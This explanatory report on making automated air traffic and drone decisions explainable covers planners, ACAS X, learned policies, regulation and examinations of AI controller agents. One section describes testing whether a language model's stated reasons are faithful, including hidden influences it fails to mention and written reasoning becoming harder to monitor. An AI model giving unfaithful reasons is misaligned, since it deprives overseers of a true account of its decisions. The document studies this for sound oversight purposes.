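2. When it finds a conflict, it classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative direction and relative speed. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations.
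3. It traces the conflict back to the parts of the two plans responsible, in this case the instructions to stay on the centre line.
4. It takes the highest-ranked remedy from a list based on controllers' expertise. Here, each aircraft moves to the lane on its own left. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and the aircraft should stay within 1 mile of them, which leaves at least 5.
5. It inserts the change into the plans, leaves the rest alone, and simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it tries to resolve that too, up to a limit of three changes in sequence. If this fails, it undoes the latest change and tries the next remedy.

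Because Mallard records the origin of each change, a controller can replay the conflict, its classification, the chosen remedy and the resulting plan. The record may also show that Mallard changed lanes instead of telling one aircraft to descend because it never tried a descent, a fact that a plausible explanation might hide. Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes the simulation, so it is faithful to describe that plan as the first safe option on the list, but not as the best option.

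Once Mallard has moved an aircraft to one side, it does not move the aircraft back until the danger has passed. This prevents it from alternating between two incompatible remedies, but it means the reason for one instruction may lie in an earlier one. A display that showed only the current traffic would omit that reason.

Kent and colleagues propose the full replay for training and review, and a much simpler display of planned paths and instructions for live work. Controllers who walked through examples thought Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own. This is encouraging, but the team had tested only a few simple scenarios and had not yet measured whether either display helps controllers.

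### Why this route and not another?

Someone who asks why a drone is waiting usually has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" by comparing the two. The following values are illustrative and belong to a different flight from the earlier ones:

| Option | Journey time | Closest distance to the aircraft | At least 2,000 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
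| Fly straight on | 300 s | 1,580 m | No |
| Wait | 340 s | 3,000 m | Yes |
| Detour | 365 s | 2,400 m | Yes |

The planner chooses the fastest option that keeps the drone at least 2,000 m from the aircraft. It rejects flying straight on because that would bring the drone 420 m too close, and it chooses waiting over the detour because waiting is 25 seconds faster. Waiting also keeps the drone farther from the aircraft than the detour would, but that difference does not affect the choice. "Waiting is safer than the detour" would therefore be an unfaithful explanation, even though it is true.

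A good contrastive explanation can also include what would change the choice. If a second aircraft added more than 25 seconds to the wait, the drone would take the detour. If the landing aircraft turned and left at least 2,000 m, the drone would fly straight on. Raising the minimum to 2,500 m would rule out the detour but not change the choice, because the drone is already waiting.

These reversals depend on the planner treating 2,000 m as a fixed limit. Another planner might add a penalty of 0.1 seconds for every metre below 2,000. Flying straight on would then count as 300 + 42 = 342 seconds, so the planner would still choose to wait, at 340. But if the wait grew by three seconds, this planner would send the drone straight on, passing 1,580 m from the aircraft. An explanation of either planner's decision to wait could cite the 2,000 m minimum, so a controller would learn much more from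 the condition that reverses the choice.

Contrastive explanations are harder for a planner that searches a map, because the route somebody asks about may not be one it has evaluated. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) summarises a method by Brandão and colleagues that calculates the smallest change to the map that would make the person's preferred route the best one. For the medical drone, that change might be reopening one closed block of airspace.

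Another approach, model reconciliation, assumes that people need an explanation when their understanding of the problem differs from the system's. A supervisor who thinks the minimum is 1,500 m needs only the correct figure to see why the drone is waiting. But Zou and Borst observe that the software has to guess what the supervisor believes, and that a wrong guess produces a useless explanation.

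### Watching a route planner search

Zou and Borst preferred to show people the search itself. Many route planners build a search tree, a branching set of partial routes that grows from the starting point. A common method, A*, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Zou and Borst's visualiser lets users click on any explored point to see a route through it and how much longer that route is than the chosen one, without running a new search. But part of that route may be only an expected path to the destination, so the route could be longer than shown if something is in the way.

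Extracting this information can slow the planner down. In tests on about 230,000 routing problems, storing a complete search tree at every step made A* take about 70 times as long on one set of maps. Recording only the new branches added between 17 and 25 per cent to its running time, depending on the maps. Software can rebuild the trees later, which is slow but doesn't delay the route. For a drone that has under a minute to react, it makes sense to record only the new branches and rebuild the trees afterwards.

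Zou and Borst tested what people learn from the picture with 40 staff and students at Delft who had no detailed knowledge of route-planning algorithms. Half studied Theta*, which searches a grid and straightens the result, and half studied Informed RRT*, which tries random points and then concentrates on the area that could contain a shorter route. Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the route changed. They answered the same eight questions at five levels of detail and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

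| Information added | Theta*: correct | Theta*: confidence | Informed RRT*: correct | Informed RRT*: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the search area | 32% | 59 | 47% | 57 |
| Grid or random points | 42% | 63 | 53% | 62 |
| Explored points | 44% | 66 | 57% | 65 |
| Search tree | 49% | 70 | 61% | 70 |
| Animation of the search | 54% | 75 | 63% | 73 |

People understood more as they were shown more, but even with the animation they answered only slightly more than half the questions about Theta* correctly. Guessing every answer would have scored about 31 per cent, because two of the eight questions were true or false and the others had four possible answers. People could also decline to answer. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

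Confidence also rose when people were wrong. The display drew Theta*'s search points as whole squares, which led some participants to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Others saw the search jump around and concluded that Theta* was choosing at random, when it was choosing by lowest total cost. The animation was faithful because it came directly from the algorithm, but even a faithful animation can mislead people who have to guess the rule behind it. A sentence stating the rule might have helped them more.

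These participants had an hour and did not have to supervise traffic. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people supervised simulated drone traffic under time pressure. The participants in that experiment found the closest point of approach the most useful information. When the planner failed to find a route, they usually looked for changes in the constraints and for details of the search. The search trees from planners that use random points seemed especially helpful, probably because they showed which areas were likely to be free of conflicts.

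### Advice from a table of costs

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of the rules with a table that gives the expected penalty for every available advisory in each possible encounter. The system picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that near-collisions have large penalties and advisories small ones, so the system issues an alert only when it is worth the disturbance. Strengthening or reversing an advisory adds a further small penalty.

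The designers calculate the table before any flight, starting from the moment of a possible collision and working backwards. In a simplified form, the cost of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

The sum covers every situation s′ that could come next, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities allow for pilots who respond slowly and for changes in the other aircraft's speed. The calculation starts with the situations one step before a possible collision, then moves to those two steps before, and so on.

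During a flight, the sensors can't establish exactly where the other aircraft is, so ACAS X averages the costs over the possibilities. In this illustrative example, the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, with a 60 per cent chance of being slightly above and a 40 per cent chance of being slightly below:

| Action | Cost if above | Cost if below | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 90 | 10 | 58 |
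| Descend | 10 | 90 | 42 |
| No advisory yet | 30 | 30 | 30 |

ACAS X issues no advisory. A few seconds later, the sensor data may indicate a 95 per cent chance that the aircraft is above. The average penalty for descending is then only 14, so ACAS X issues the advisory.

This silence looks like a fault to a pilot. Katz and colleagues explain such behaviour with policy plots, maps that colour each position of the other aircraft according to the advisory ACAS X would give. Their simplified example shows no advisory when the two aircraft are level, because the other aircraft's future path is uncertain and waiting will show whether to climb or descend. It also shows none just before a collision, when neither manoeuvre would work any more. ACAS X is also silent when there is no danger, so a pilot cannot tell from the silence alone which of these three situations applies.

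The table sometimes gives only part of the reason, because ACAS X adds further costs during the flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. If the other aircraft has the same kind of equipment and has already chosen to descend, it sends the message "do not descend", and ACAS X adds a large cost to descending. An engineer who consulted only the table might conclude that ACAS X chose to climb because climbing was the better manoeuvre, when the actual reason was the message.

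The version for uncrewed aircraft also considers its own previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists this among seven inputs, alongside distance, angles, speeds and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The system's five horizontal outputs are weak and strong turns to each side, and "clear of conflict". Two drones in identical positions can get different advice because one of them is already turning, so a snapshot of the traffic isn't enough to explain either decision.

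Designers also need to explain patterns of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way to search simulations for the most likely failures. Lee and colleagues grouped simulated near-collisions from the development of ACAS X using a decision tree whose questions could cover a whole encounter, such as whether an advisory was ever active while the pilot was responding. The method selects short questions that separate the categories well. However, it measures how easy a question is to interpret by counting its symbols, which doesn't prove that engineers would understand it.

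### Reasons behind learned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The result is a policy, which turns each situation into an action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a policy that slows small drones down, speeds them up or leaves their speed unchanged. With accurate satellite navigation, it allows almost no near-collisions in simulation. But its safe behaviour comes from penalties during millions of practice encounters, and it contains no explicit rule about separation that could be logged.

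The rewards used to train an agent are a good place to look for reasons, because researchers usually add several together. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses a reward with five parts, in which separation plays the largest role. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) combines penalties for leaving the route, coming too close to another aircraft and issuing too many instructions. An agent trained this way may leave an aircraft slightly off its route because the penalty for another instruction would outweigh the benefit.

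Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. Instead of predicting one total for each action, the software predicts each kind of reward and then adds them up. For the medical drone, the predictions might be as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| Expected reward | Fly on | Hover | Advantage of hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | −50 | −2 | +48 |
| Delay | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Battery | −10 | −14 | −4 |
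| Total | −60 | −24 | +36 |

The drone hovers because the expected gain in separation outweighs the delay and the extra battery use. This explanation is faithful if the software adds up these expected effects and chooses the action with the highest total. Many policies, including the one for slowing small drones, directly produce a probability for each action. Engineers could add separate predictions of these effects to such a policy, but the policy would not have used them to choose its action.

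*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by showing when each predicted reward would arrive. If most of the separation penalty for flying on lies 75 seconds ahead, a controller knows roughly how long there is to act. But the labels still need interpretation, because the air traffic control agent's safety penalty never quite disappears, even when two aircraft are predicted to stay well over 5 nautical miles apart. "For safety" could therefore mean that the agent prevented a collision or that it slightly widened a comfortable gap.

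When the software has only a single reward or a policy that nobody can interpret, researchers can train a simpler model, such as a surrogate decision tree, on many examples of what the policy did. The tree reaches each decision through a few questions, such as "Is an aircraft within 3 km?" and "Is it descending?", and that path serves as the explanation.

The tree is a different program from the policy, and the two can disagree. A test might use 1,000 simulated encounters, of which 950 are normal landings and 50 are abandoned ones. If the tree matches the policy in all the normal landings but only 20 of the abandoned ones, it is 97 per cent accurate overall but only 40 per cent accurate for abandoned landings, when a controller most needs to know what the drone will do. Even where the two programs agree, they may do so for different reasons. The tree might use the time of day because the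 airport is busy in the morning, while the policy responds to the aircraft themselves.

### What an importance score leaves out

Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP technique, divide a decision among the inputs that contributed to it. They come from game theory, where they share out the winnings of a team according to what each member adds. Suppose a learned policy's tendency to turn the drone depends on traffic and battery level:

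| Inputs available | Tendency to turn |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Traffic only | 0.7 |
| Battery only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Traffic adds 0.5 if it comes first (0.7 − 0.2) and 0.6 if it comes after the battery (0.9 − 0.3). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The battery adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after traffic, so its value is 0.15. These two values and the starting tendency of 0.2 add up to the final 0.9. Two inputs give only four combinations to evaluate. The seven inputs of the uncrewed version of ACAS X would give 128, and 30 inputs would give more than a billion, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

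A policy can't run without a battery reading, so the software has to substitute one, usually a typical value, and the choice affects the result. If engineers substituted a low battery reading instead, the tendency might be 0.3 with no inputs and 0.85 with traffic only. The value assigned to the battery would then fall from 0.15 to 0.025, even though the drone, the traffic and the decision were the same.

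A score of 0.55 for traffic, even if reliable, gives only traffic's share of the present decision. It doesn't show which aircraft mattered, whether the drone is turning to avoid that aircraft or to follow it, or when the drone will turn back. A drone planning to pass behind the landing aircraft could have the same scores as one planning to give up and return to Rotterdam. To predict the next move, the controller needs the drone's goal, its plan and the conditions that would change the plan, which the scores don't include.

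*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) shows how easily an importance score can look like an intention. The researchers trained an agent to guide one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone to a target by turning 5 degrees left or right, or going straight. A saliency map showed how sensitive the agent's estimate of its future reward was to small changes in each input. The zone's coordinates scored highest when the aircraft was near it, and the target became more prominent towards the end. They describe this as a shift in the agent's focus from safety to its goal.

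There are two reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. The saliency map measures what affects the value of the best action, not what makes that action better than the others. Being closer to the target might raise the value of turning left, turning right and going straight by the same amount. The target would then get a high score without influencing the choice. Also, in the set-up Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the no-fly zone is always in the middle of the map. If the agent never saw it move during training, we may learn little about how it avoids the zone from its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates. Mehmeti and colleagues didn't test the saliency maps with controllers. They plan to add reward decomposition and contrastive explanations, which would be more informative.

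### Language models as controllers

Language models can explain any decision fluently, but fluency is poor evidence that the decision is right. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic radio conversations with pilots. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.31 out of 1 for similarity to a human controller's transmissions, measured by shared sequences of words. A low score alone doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because the same good decision can be expressed in different words. But the researchers also used automated judges, and concluded that models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions.

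Giving the models a sample conversation made eight of the nine sound more like the human but didn't improve the judges' scores. The models seem to have learned radio phraseology from the sample, but not how to control air traffic. All of them improved when the researchers supplied the real conversation so far instead of letting each model build on its own earlier transmissions. An early mistake could evidently affect everything that followed, presumably including any reasons the model gave.

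It is safer to let a conventional program find the solutions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes earlier systems in which controllers state their preferences in ordinary language and a language model can only filter or rank solutions from a separate solver. People can then check the solver's distances and times, although it may still be unclear why the model favored one solution.

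A language model could also just translate a planner's log into a sentence. This is useful if the wording has to suit different people, but the model might add a motive that isn't in the log. For the few messages a controller needs during a flight, the template from the beginning of this section is safer because it can't add a motive or anything else that isn't in the log.

### Testing a stated reason

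Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. Say a language model decides that the medical drone should hover and gives the landing aircraft as its reason. Engineers run the same situation 100 times with the aircraft and 100 times without it. If the model chooses to hover 96 times with the aircraft and 93 times without, the aircraft made little difference, and the stated reason is probably unfaithful. If the second figure is 4, the reason is much more credible. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

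The result can be misleading because a decision can have two sufficient causes. The drone might hover both because of the aircraft and because the laboratory has asked it to delay its arrival. Removing only the aircraft would not change the decision, even though it was one of the reasons. To identify both causes, engineers would have to remove each one separately and then both together.

The opposite test adds a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it. For example, engineers could insert a note saying that the supervisor likes cautious decisions. If the share of hovers then rises from 40 to 80 per cent but the model still cites only traffic and battery, its explanations omit something that changed many of its decisions.

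Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it could have influenced the decision, unlike a reason written afterwards. To test this, engineers can alter a step in the reasoning, for example by replacing 1,580 m with 2,580 m, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer in some other way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

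The same idea works for other kinds of explanation. If a surrogate tree gives "aircraft within 3 km" as the reason for a turn, moving the aircraft to 3.5 km should stop both the tree and the original policy from choosing the turn. If an input has a high Shapley value, replacing it should change the decision more than replacing an input with a low one. Such tests show how often a method is right in the situations engineers thought to include. They can't certify that the particular explanation on a controller's screen is right, especially in an unusual situation.

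### Explaining a model afterwards or building one people can inspect

These difficulties have persuaded some researchers that explanations added afterwards don't belong in high-stakes work. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simplified account of an opaque model may not match the original, and that designers should, whenever possible, use models people can inspect directly. Zou and Borst cite the suggestion by Zhu and colleagues that such accounts are really "observations", because they describe a model's behaviour without explaining what produces it.

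The usual objection to an inspectable model is that it may perform worse, and sometimes it does. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that Mallard can only choose manoeuvres from its list, is designed mainly for conflicts between two aircraft, and must hand control back to people when severe weather makes the fixed routes unusable. A learned policy might do better in all these cases. But its advantage in simulation may not carry over to real traffic, and Katz and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning is often brittle and needs careful tuning to be safe.

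Engineers can read every rule in TCAS and look up any entry in the ACAS X table, but they need simulations and plots to understand how either system behaves overall. Because they can inspect the rules and entries, they can always check an explanation against the actual decision. Efforts to save memory could remove some of this advantage. Katz and colleagues describe attempts to compress the ACAS X table with a neural network, which would replace a list of costs with an approximation that is harder to check.

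Designers can make different choices for different parts of the same aircraft. The small-drone policy that changes speed, for instance, works with a separate safety filter designed for poor satellite navigation. If a filter of this kind enforces a fixed minimum distance, the system can report a faithful reason for each override, even though nobody can fully explain the action the policy had chosen. These reasons cover the interventions that matter most for safety, but not the ordinary manoeuvres in between.

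The medical drone hardly needs a learned policy to choose between flying on, waiting and taking a detour, because a planner can compare the three options and record the result. But it may need a neural network to recognise people in a field where it has to land. The network could supply only the probability that the field is empty, and a written rule could decide whether to land. A supervisor would then see the probability and the rule beside the picture of the field.

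## What do regulators and accident investigators need to see?

A supervisor looking at a picture of a field has seconds to decide whether the drone may land there. If it lands on someone, investigators can spend months studying the same picture, the network's output, the landing rule and all the software's intermediate calculations. They can read a complete trace instead of short messages, rerun the software with small changes to the situation, and ask its engineers what each value means.

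Under ICAO's rules, safety investigators look for the causes of an accident so that others can prevent the next one. They don't apportion blame. Courts and insurers do that, often using similar evidence. Regulators have to judge beforehand whether a system is fit to fly, and whether anyone could explain its decisions if it crashed.

The Überlingen investigators learned from the crew's recorded conversation why the Tupolev had descended against its TCAS advisory. Without the recording, they would have known only that the advisory was to climb and the aircraft descended. An autonomous drone has no cockpit conversation, so investigators can learn the reasons for its actions only if its software records them.

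### Separate grades for separate audiences

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that makes transparency testable. The engineering association IEEE has since ratified it (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). The standard has a separate transparency scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system reaches a level if it has the feature that the level requires.

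For users, the draft's level 1 is a manual and level 2 an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?" The investigators' scale is about records. Applied to the medical drone's hover, it looks like this:

| Level | Requirement in the draft | Medical drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording of the surroundings | Video of the airspace ahead |
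| 2 | Time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors | The aircraft's reported positions; the motors stopping the drone |
| 3 | High-level decisions, in a standard format | "Hover", after 40 seconds |
| 4 | Reasons for those decisions | Flying on would bring the drone within 1,580 m of the aircraft, and the minimum is 2,000 m |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A replay on a map |

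Suppose the drone reaches level 4 for users but only level 3 for investigators. During the flight, its supervisor can ask what it would do if the pilot abandoned the landing, and get an answer. After an accident, investigators can establish that the software chose to hover but not why. The standard permits this combination because the scales are independent.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a drone could comply by coming with a manual. Winfield and colleagues admit that just claiming compliance would be misleading, and they want manufacturers to choose the levels by assessing what harm the system could do. In one example, a hospital cleaning robot needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A drone that chooses its own route past airliners should have to reach at least level 4.

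The drafters disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or the system should also interpret it. An interpretation is easier to read but can introduce errors. Investigators should get both the log and the interpretation, so they can check the stated reason for a decision against the values the software used.

Certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system. At the higher levels, this includes the source code and anything else needed to repeat the tests, such as the origin of the training data. Lawyers may want the company's quality records and risk assessments. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that ran the Zurich control centre over the Überlingen collision. Neither aircraft's recorder could have captured the night staffing or the maintenance work in the control room.

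### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it would record what the robot's sensors detect, what its motors do, its internal status and its high-level decisions. It would timestamp every entry, survive an accident and overwrite its oldest data when full.

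A recorder needs enough memory to cover the period when the software makes its plan. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while one in a car may keep only 30 seconds. If the medical drone's recorder had kept 30 seconds and stopped at the closest point of approach, 75 seconds into the encounter, it would have lost the first 45 seconds, by the end of which the software would have made its plan.

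The box is called "ethical" partly because researchers wanted it for robots that check their own actions against ethical rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the robot's internal states would show an investigator exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is reasonable if the states are rules and goals, but an investigator given the thousands of numbers inside a neural network would still have to infer the reason.

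In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident involving a volunteer in a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the black box's log. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a common format for such logs. A drone's log would also need to record other air traffic and what appeared on the screens of people who may be many kilometres away.

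For the medical drone, a useful record might contain the following (the version number and the timings in the first and sixth rows are illustrative):

| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the drone received them | Aircraft 3,000 m east and 4,000 m north; report 0.4 seconds old |
| Software version and settings | Planner 3.2; minimum separation 2,000 m |
| Other constraints | Battery range 10,000 m; permitted area |
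| Options considered | Stops after 0, 400, 800 and 1,200 m; detour to the south |
| Chosen action and reason | Stop after 800 m, the fastest permitted option |
| Execution | Command at 40 seconds, drone stationary at 42 |
| What people saw and did | "Holding for landing traffic" on the supervisor's screen; no override |

Software can store the options it considers as it runs, as Mallard does with the history of its plans. Or it can save the exact inputs, the software version and any random numbers it used, so that engineers can recreate the search later and test the stated reason by changing the inputs. But rerunning the planner won't show what the supervisor saw, because a message may have arrived late or appeared behind another window.

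### What the flight path leaves out

Suppose the drone never stops. It flies east at a steady 20 m/s and passes 1,580 m from the landing aircraft. Nobody is hurt, but the drone has broken the 2,000 m minimum, and the only record of its flight is its path. Investigators can compare this with the airport's radar and calculate the distance exactly. They can't tell these six explanations apart:

| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it | Who could prevent a repeat |
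|---|---|---|
| The drone did not receive the aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts | Inputs | Whoever maintains the receiver or transmitter |
| The broadcasts put the aircraft 500 m too far east | Inputs, compared with radar | The aircraft's operator |
| Somebody had set the minimum to 1,500 m | Settings | The drone's operator |
| The planner let the cost of a delay outweigh the breach | Options and their costs | The software developer |
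| The software ordered a hover, but the drone did not respond | Commands and motor outputs | The drone's manufacturer |
| The supervisor cancelled the hover | Display and override log | The operator, or the display's designers |

The 500 m error would be enough because the closest distance depends on where the software thinks the aircraft is. If the aircraft is x metres east and y metres north of the drone, and both keep their course and speed, the closest distance is

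|60x − 20y| / √(20² + 60²)

The true position, x = 3,000 and y = 4,000, gives 1,580 m. The incorrect value x = 3,500 gives about 2,060 m, so the planner, though reasoning correctly, would find no reason to stop.

Even an override log would not settle who was responsible, because that also depends on what the supervisor saw. A supervisor who cancelled the hover after seeing a predicted distance of 1,580 m made a serious mistake, but one whose screen showed 2,060 m may have acted sensibly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the second position a "moral crumple zone", because people may blame them for the failure of a system they barely controlled. If the surviving records show only the flight path and that someone was on duty, the supervisor is the easiest person to blame.

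In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says AI systems must be open to scrutiny after a failure. It also wants protection against the punitive or commercial use of data that pilots generate. Supervisors could reasonably ask for the same protection before agreeing to have their screens recorded. If the recordings were used mainly to discipline them, they would have reason to say and type as little as possible.

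### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also separates explanations by audience. Its concept paper on AI (second issue, March 2024) distinguishes "operational" explainability from explainability for development and for use after operations. Mehmeti and colleagues describe the audiences as a system's users, its developers, and those responsible for governing and maintaining it. For the medical drone, the supervisor might see that it is holding and can wait another 73 seconds. The developers would need the planner's search and the test results, and the authorities would need the flight record and evidence that the explanations were faithful.

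EASA's latest proposals go further, but they are not yet law. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to connect these general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Both the specifications and the third issue were still proposals that September, when EASA described its work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

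According to that description, EASA (2026) wants users, organisations and authorities to have enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation and the risk. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the human's role is realistic when things go wrong, what documents and test evidence the authority can inspect, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The last question is a good one to put to the operator of the medical drone, but EASA leaves the answer to the authorities and applicants.

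The proposed specifications would require organisations to monitor AI systems in service and keep traceable records for investigations, EASA told Halldale. They would also forbid safety-related systems from learning while in operation, so engineers would have to make any changes through documented updates. This would make the version number in the drone's record much more useful. If the software changed itself during flights, investigators would need a copy of the network from the moment of the decision.

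The EU's AI Act affects aviation mainly through EASA's rules. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, information for users and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account, and EASA has responded with NPA 2025-07. The medical drone's operator therefore can't work out its duties from the Act alone, and the aviation rules that would specify them are unfinished. Those rules could affect both the drone and the program that manages its traffic, because Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists collision avoidance by drones and conflict management in U-space among the AI uses EASA is considering.

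The American and British regulators have published more general plans, neither of which is a regulation. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn afterwards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, which helps keep responsibility with the people who design and use it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) includes transparency and explainability among the principles in its 2024 AI strategy. Under the FAA's proposed drone rule, operators would record the purpose of their flights, but this wouldn't explain why the drone failed to stop.

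The usual way of certifying aviation software fits learned systems badly, which is a problem for all these regulators. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers link every requirement to a piece of the design, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. An inspector can trace a requirement such as "hover if an aircraft will pass within 2,000 m" to the relevant lines of code, or trace those lines back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network has no such chain, because its behaviour comes from training and from its learned weights. A finished network can still give the same output every time it gets the same input, but nobody can point to the part that carries out a particular requirement. ED-324, an industry standard for AI in aviation, was still in development in June 2026, with a target date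 of December.

### An examination for machines

If nobody can trace a system's behaviour to its requirements, a regulator could test the system by watching what it does, as an examiner tests a trainee controller by watching the trainee control traffic.

Project Bluebird, the British partnership behind Hawk, Falcon and Mallard, has tried this. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course that NATS gives new controllers, which must meet training requirements set by British law and the CAA. In 15 workshops over a year, controllers and instructors helped decide which of the course's objectives a machine could reasonably attempt. The agents practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The final exercises are kept hidden from the agents, as they are from human trainees.

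The examination consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each one, grades the agent on a four-point scale and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in four areas: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The assessor has no fixed pass mark and can forgive a small isolated error, but not a pattern of errors.

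| Agent and date of test | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas and Falcon in three. Hawk's developers then used the assessors' comments to make it spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner. By August, Hawk was unsatisfactory only in safety, but neither agent has passed.

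Falcon never let two aircraft come too close, but the assessors failed it on safety because it did not always ensure that they would stay apart. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that remain safe if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller can clear an aircraft to climb no higher than 1,000 feet below another, so that the two stay separated even if the radio fails. The assessors found that Hawk had also kept aircraft apart throughout, but had given one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. An experienced examiner can therefore find weaknesses that a count of near-collisions would miss, without knowing how the agent reached its decisions.

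Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. One measure of agreement, Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. That is far better than chance, but two instructors could still differ about the same run. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees, which is encouraging for the method.

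The examination tests much less than a licence would require. It covers only the basics of the job and leaves out radio communication, because the agents send their instructions directly to the simulator. Hawk's second test also seems to have used the same three exercises as its first, so its developers may have fixed faults in those situations that remain in others. Bluebird designed both the agents and the examination. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss more formal arrangements with the regulator.

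### What an examination can miss

Three half-hour runs are too short to show how often an agent makes serious mistakes. If an agent loses separation at random twice an hour on average, a dangerous rate for a real controller, it still has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of getting through 90 minutes without doing so. Examiners can accept a short test of a human trainee partly because they already know a great deal about people. A trainee who handles one aircraft overtaking another at 12 knots will almost certainly manage at 14, and the examiner can ask what they would do at 40. A learned policy's success at 12 knots gives no such assurance about other speeds.

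More tests help, but mostly with common situations. Suppose the medical drone's software passes 1,000 simulated encounters with landing aircraft, of which 20 include an abandoned landing (the numbers are illustrative). If it fails a proportion p of a certain kind of encounter, its chance of passing n independent encounters of that kind is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the software failed in 0.3 per cent of cases, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 1,000 cases, so its overall failure rate is probably lower than that. But it could mishandle 14 per cent of abandoned landings, about one in seven, and still have the same chance of a perfect score on the 20 tested.

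Engineers can fix this by simulating 3,000 abandoned landings, which would bring the figure down to 0.1 per cent, but they have to think of the situation first. In the Rotterdam example, one program holds the drone until no aircraft is within 5 km, and another sends it on its way when the battery runs low. If every test begins with a full battery, both programs pass all 3,000 tests. Somebody who can read the second program's rule will see the need to repeat the tests with a low battery.

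*Explainable AI* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It contrasts "trust by performance" with "trust by understanding", and warns that certification by performance alone leaves it unclear where a system stops being reliable, how it fails and who is liable. It recommends using performance and explanation together. This is right, as long as regulators don't accept a good explanation in place of tests. Even a system with readable rules, such as TCAS, needs testing.

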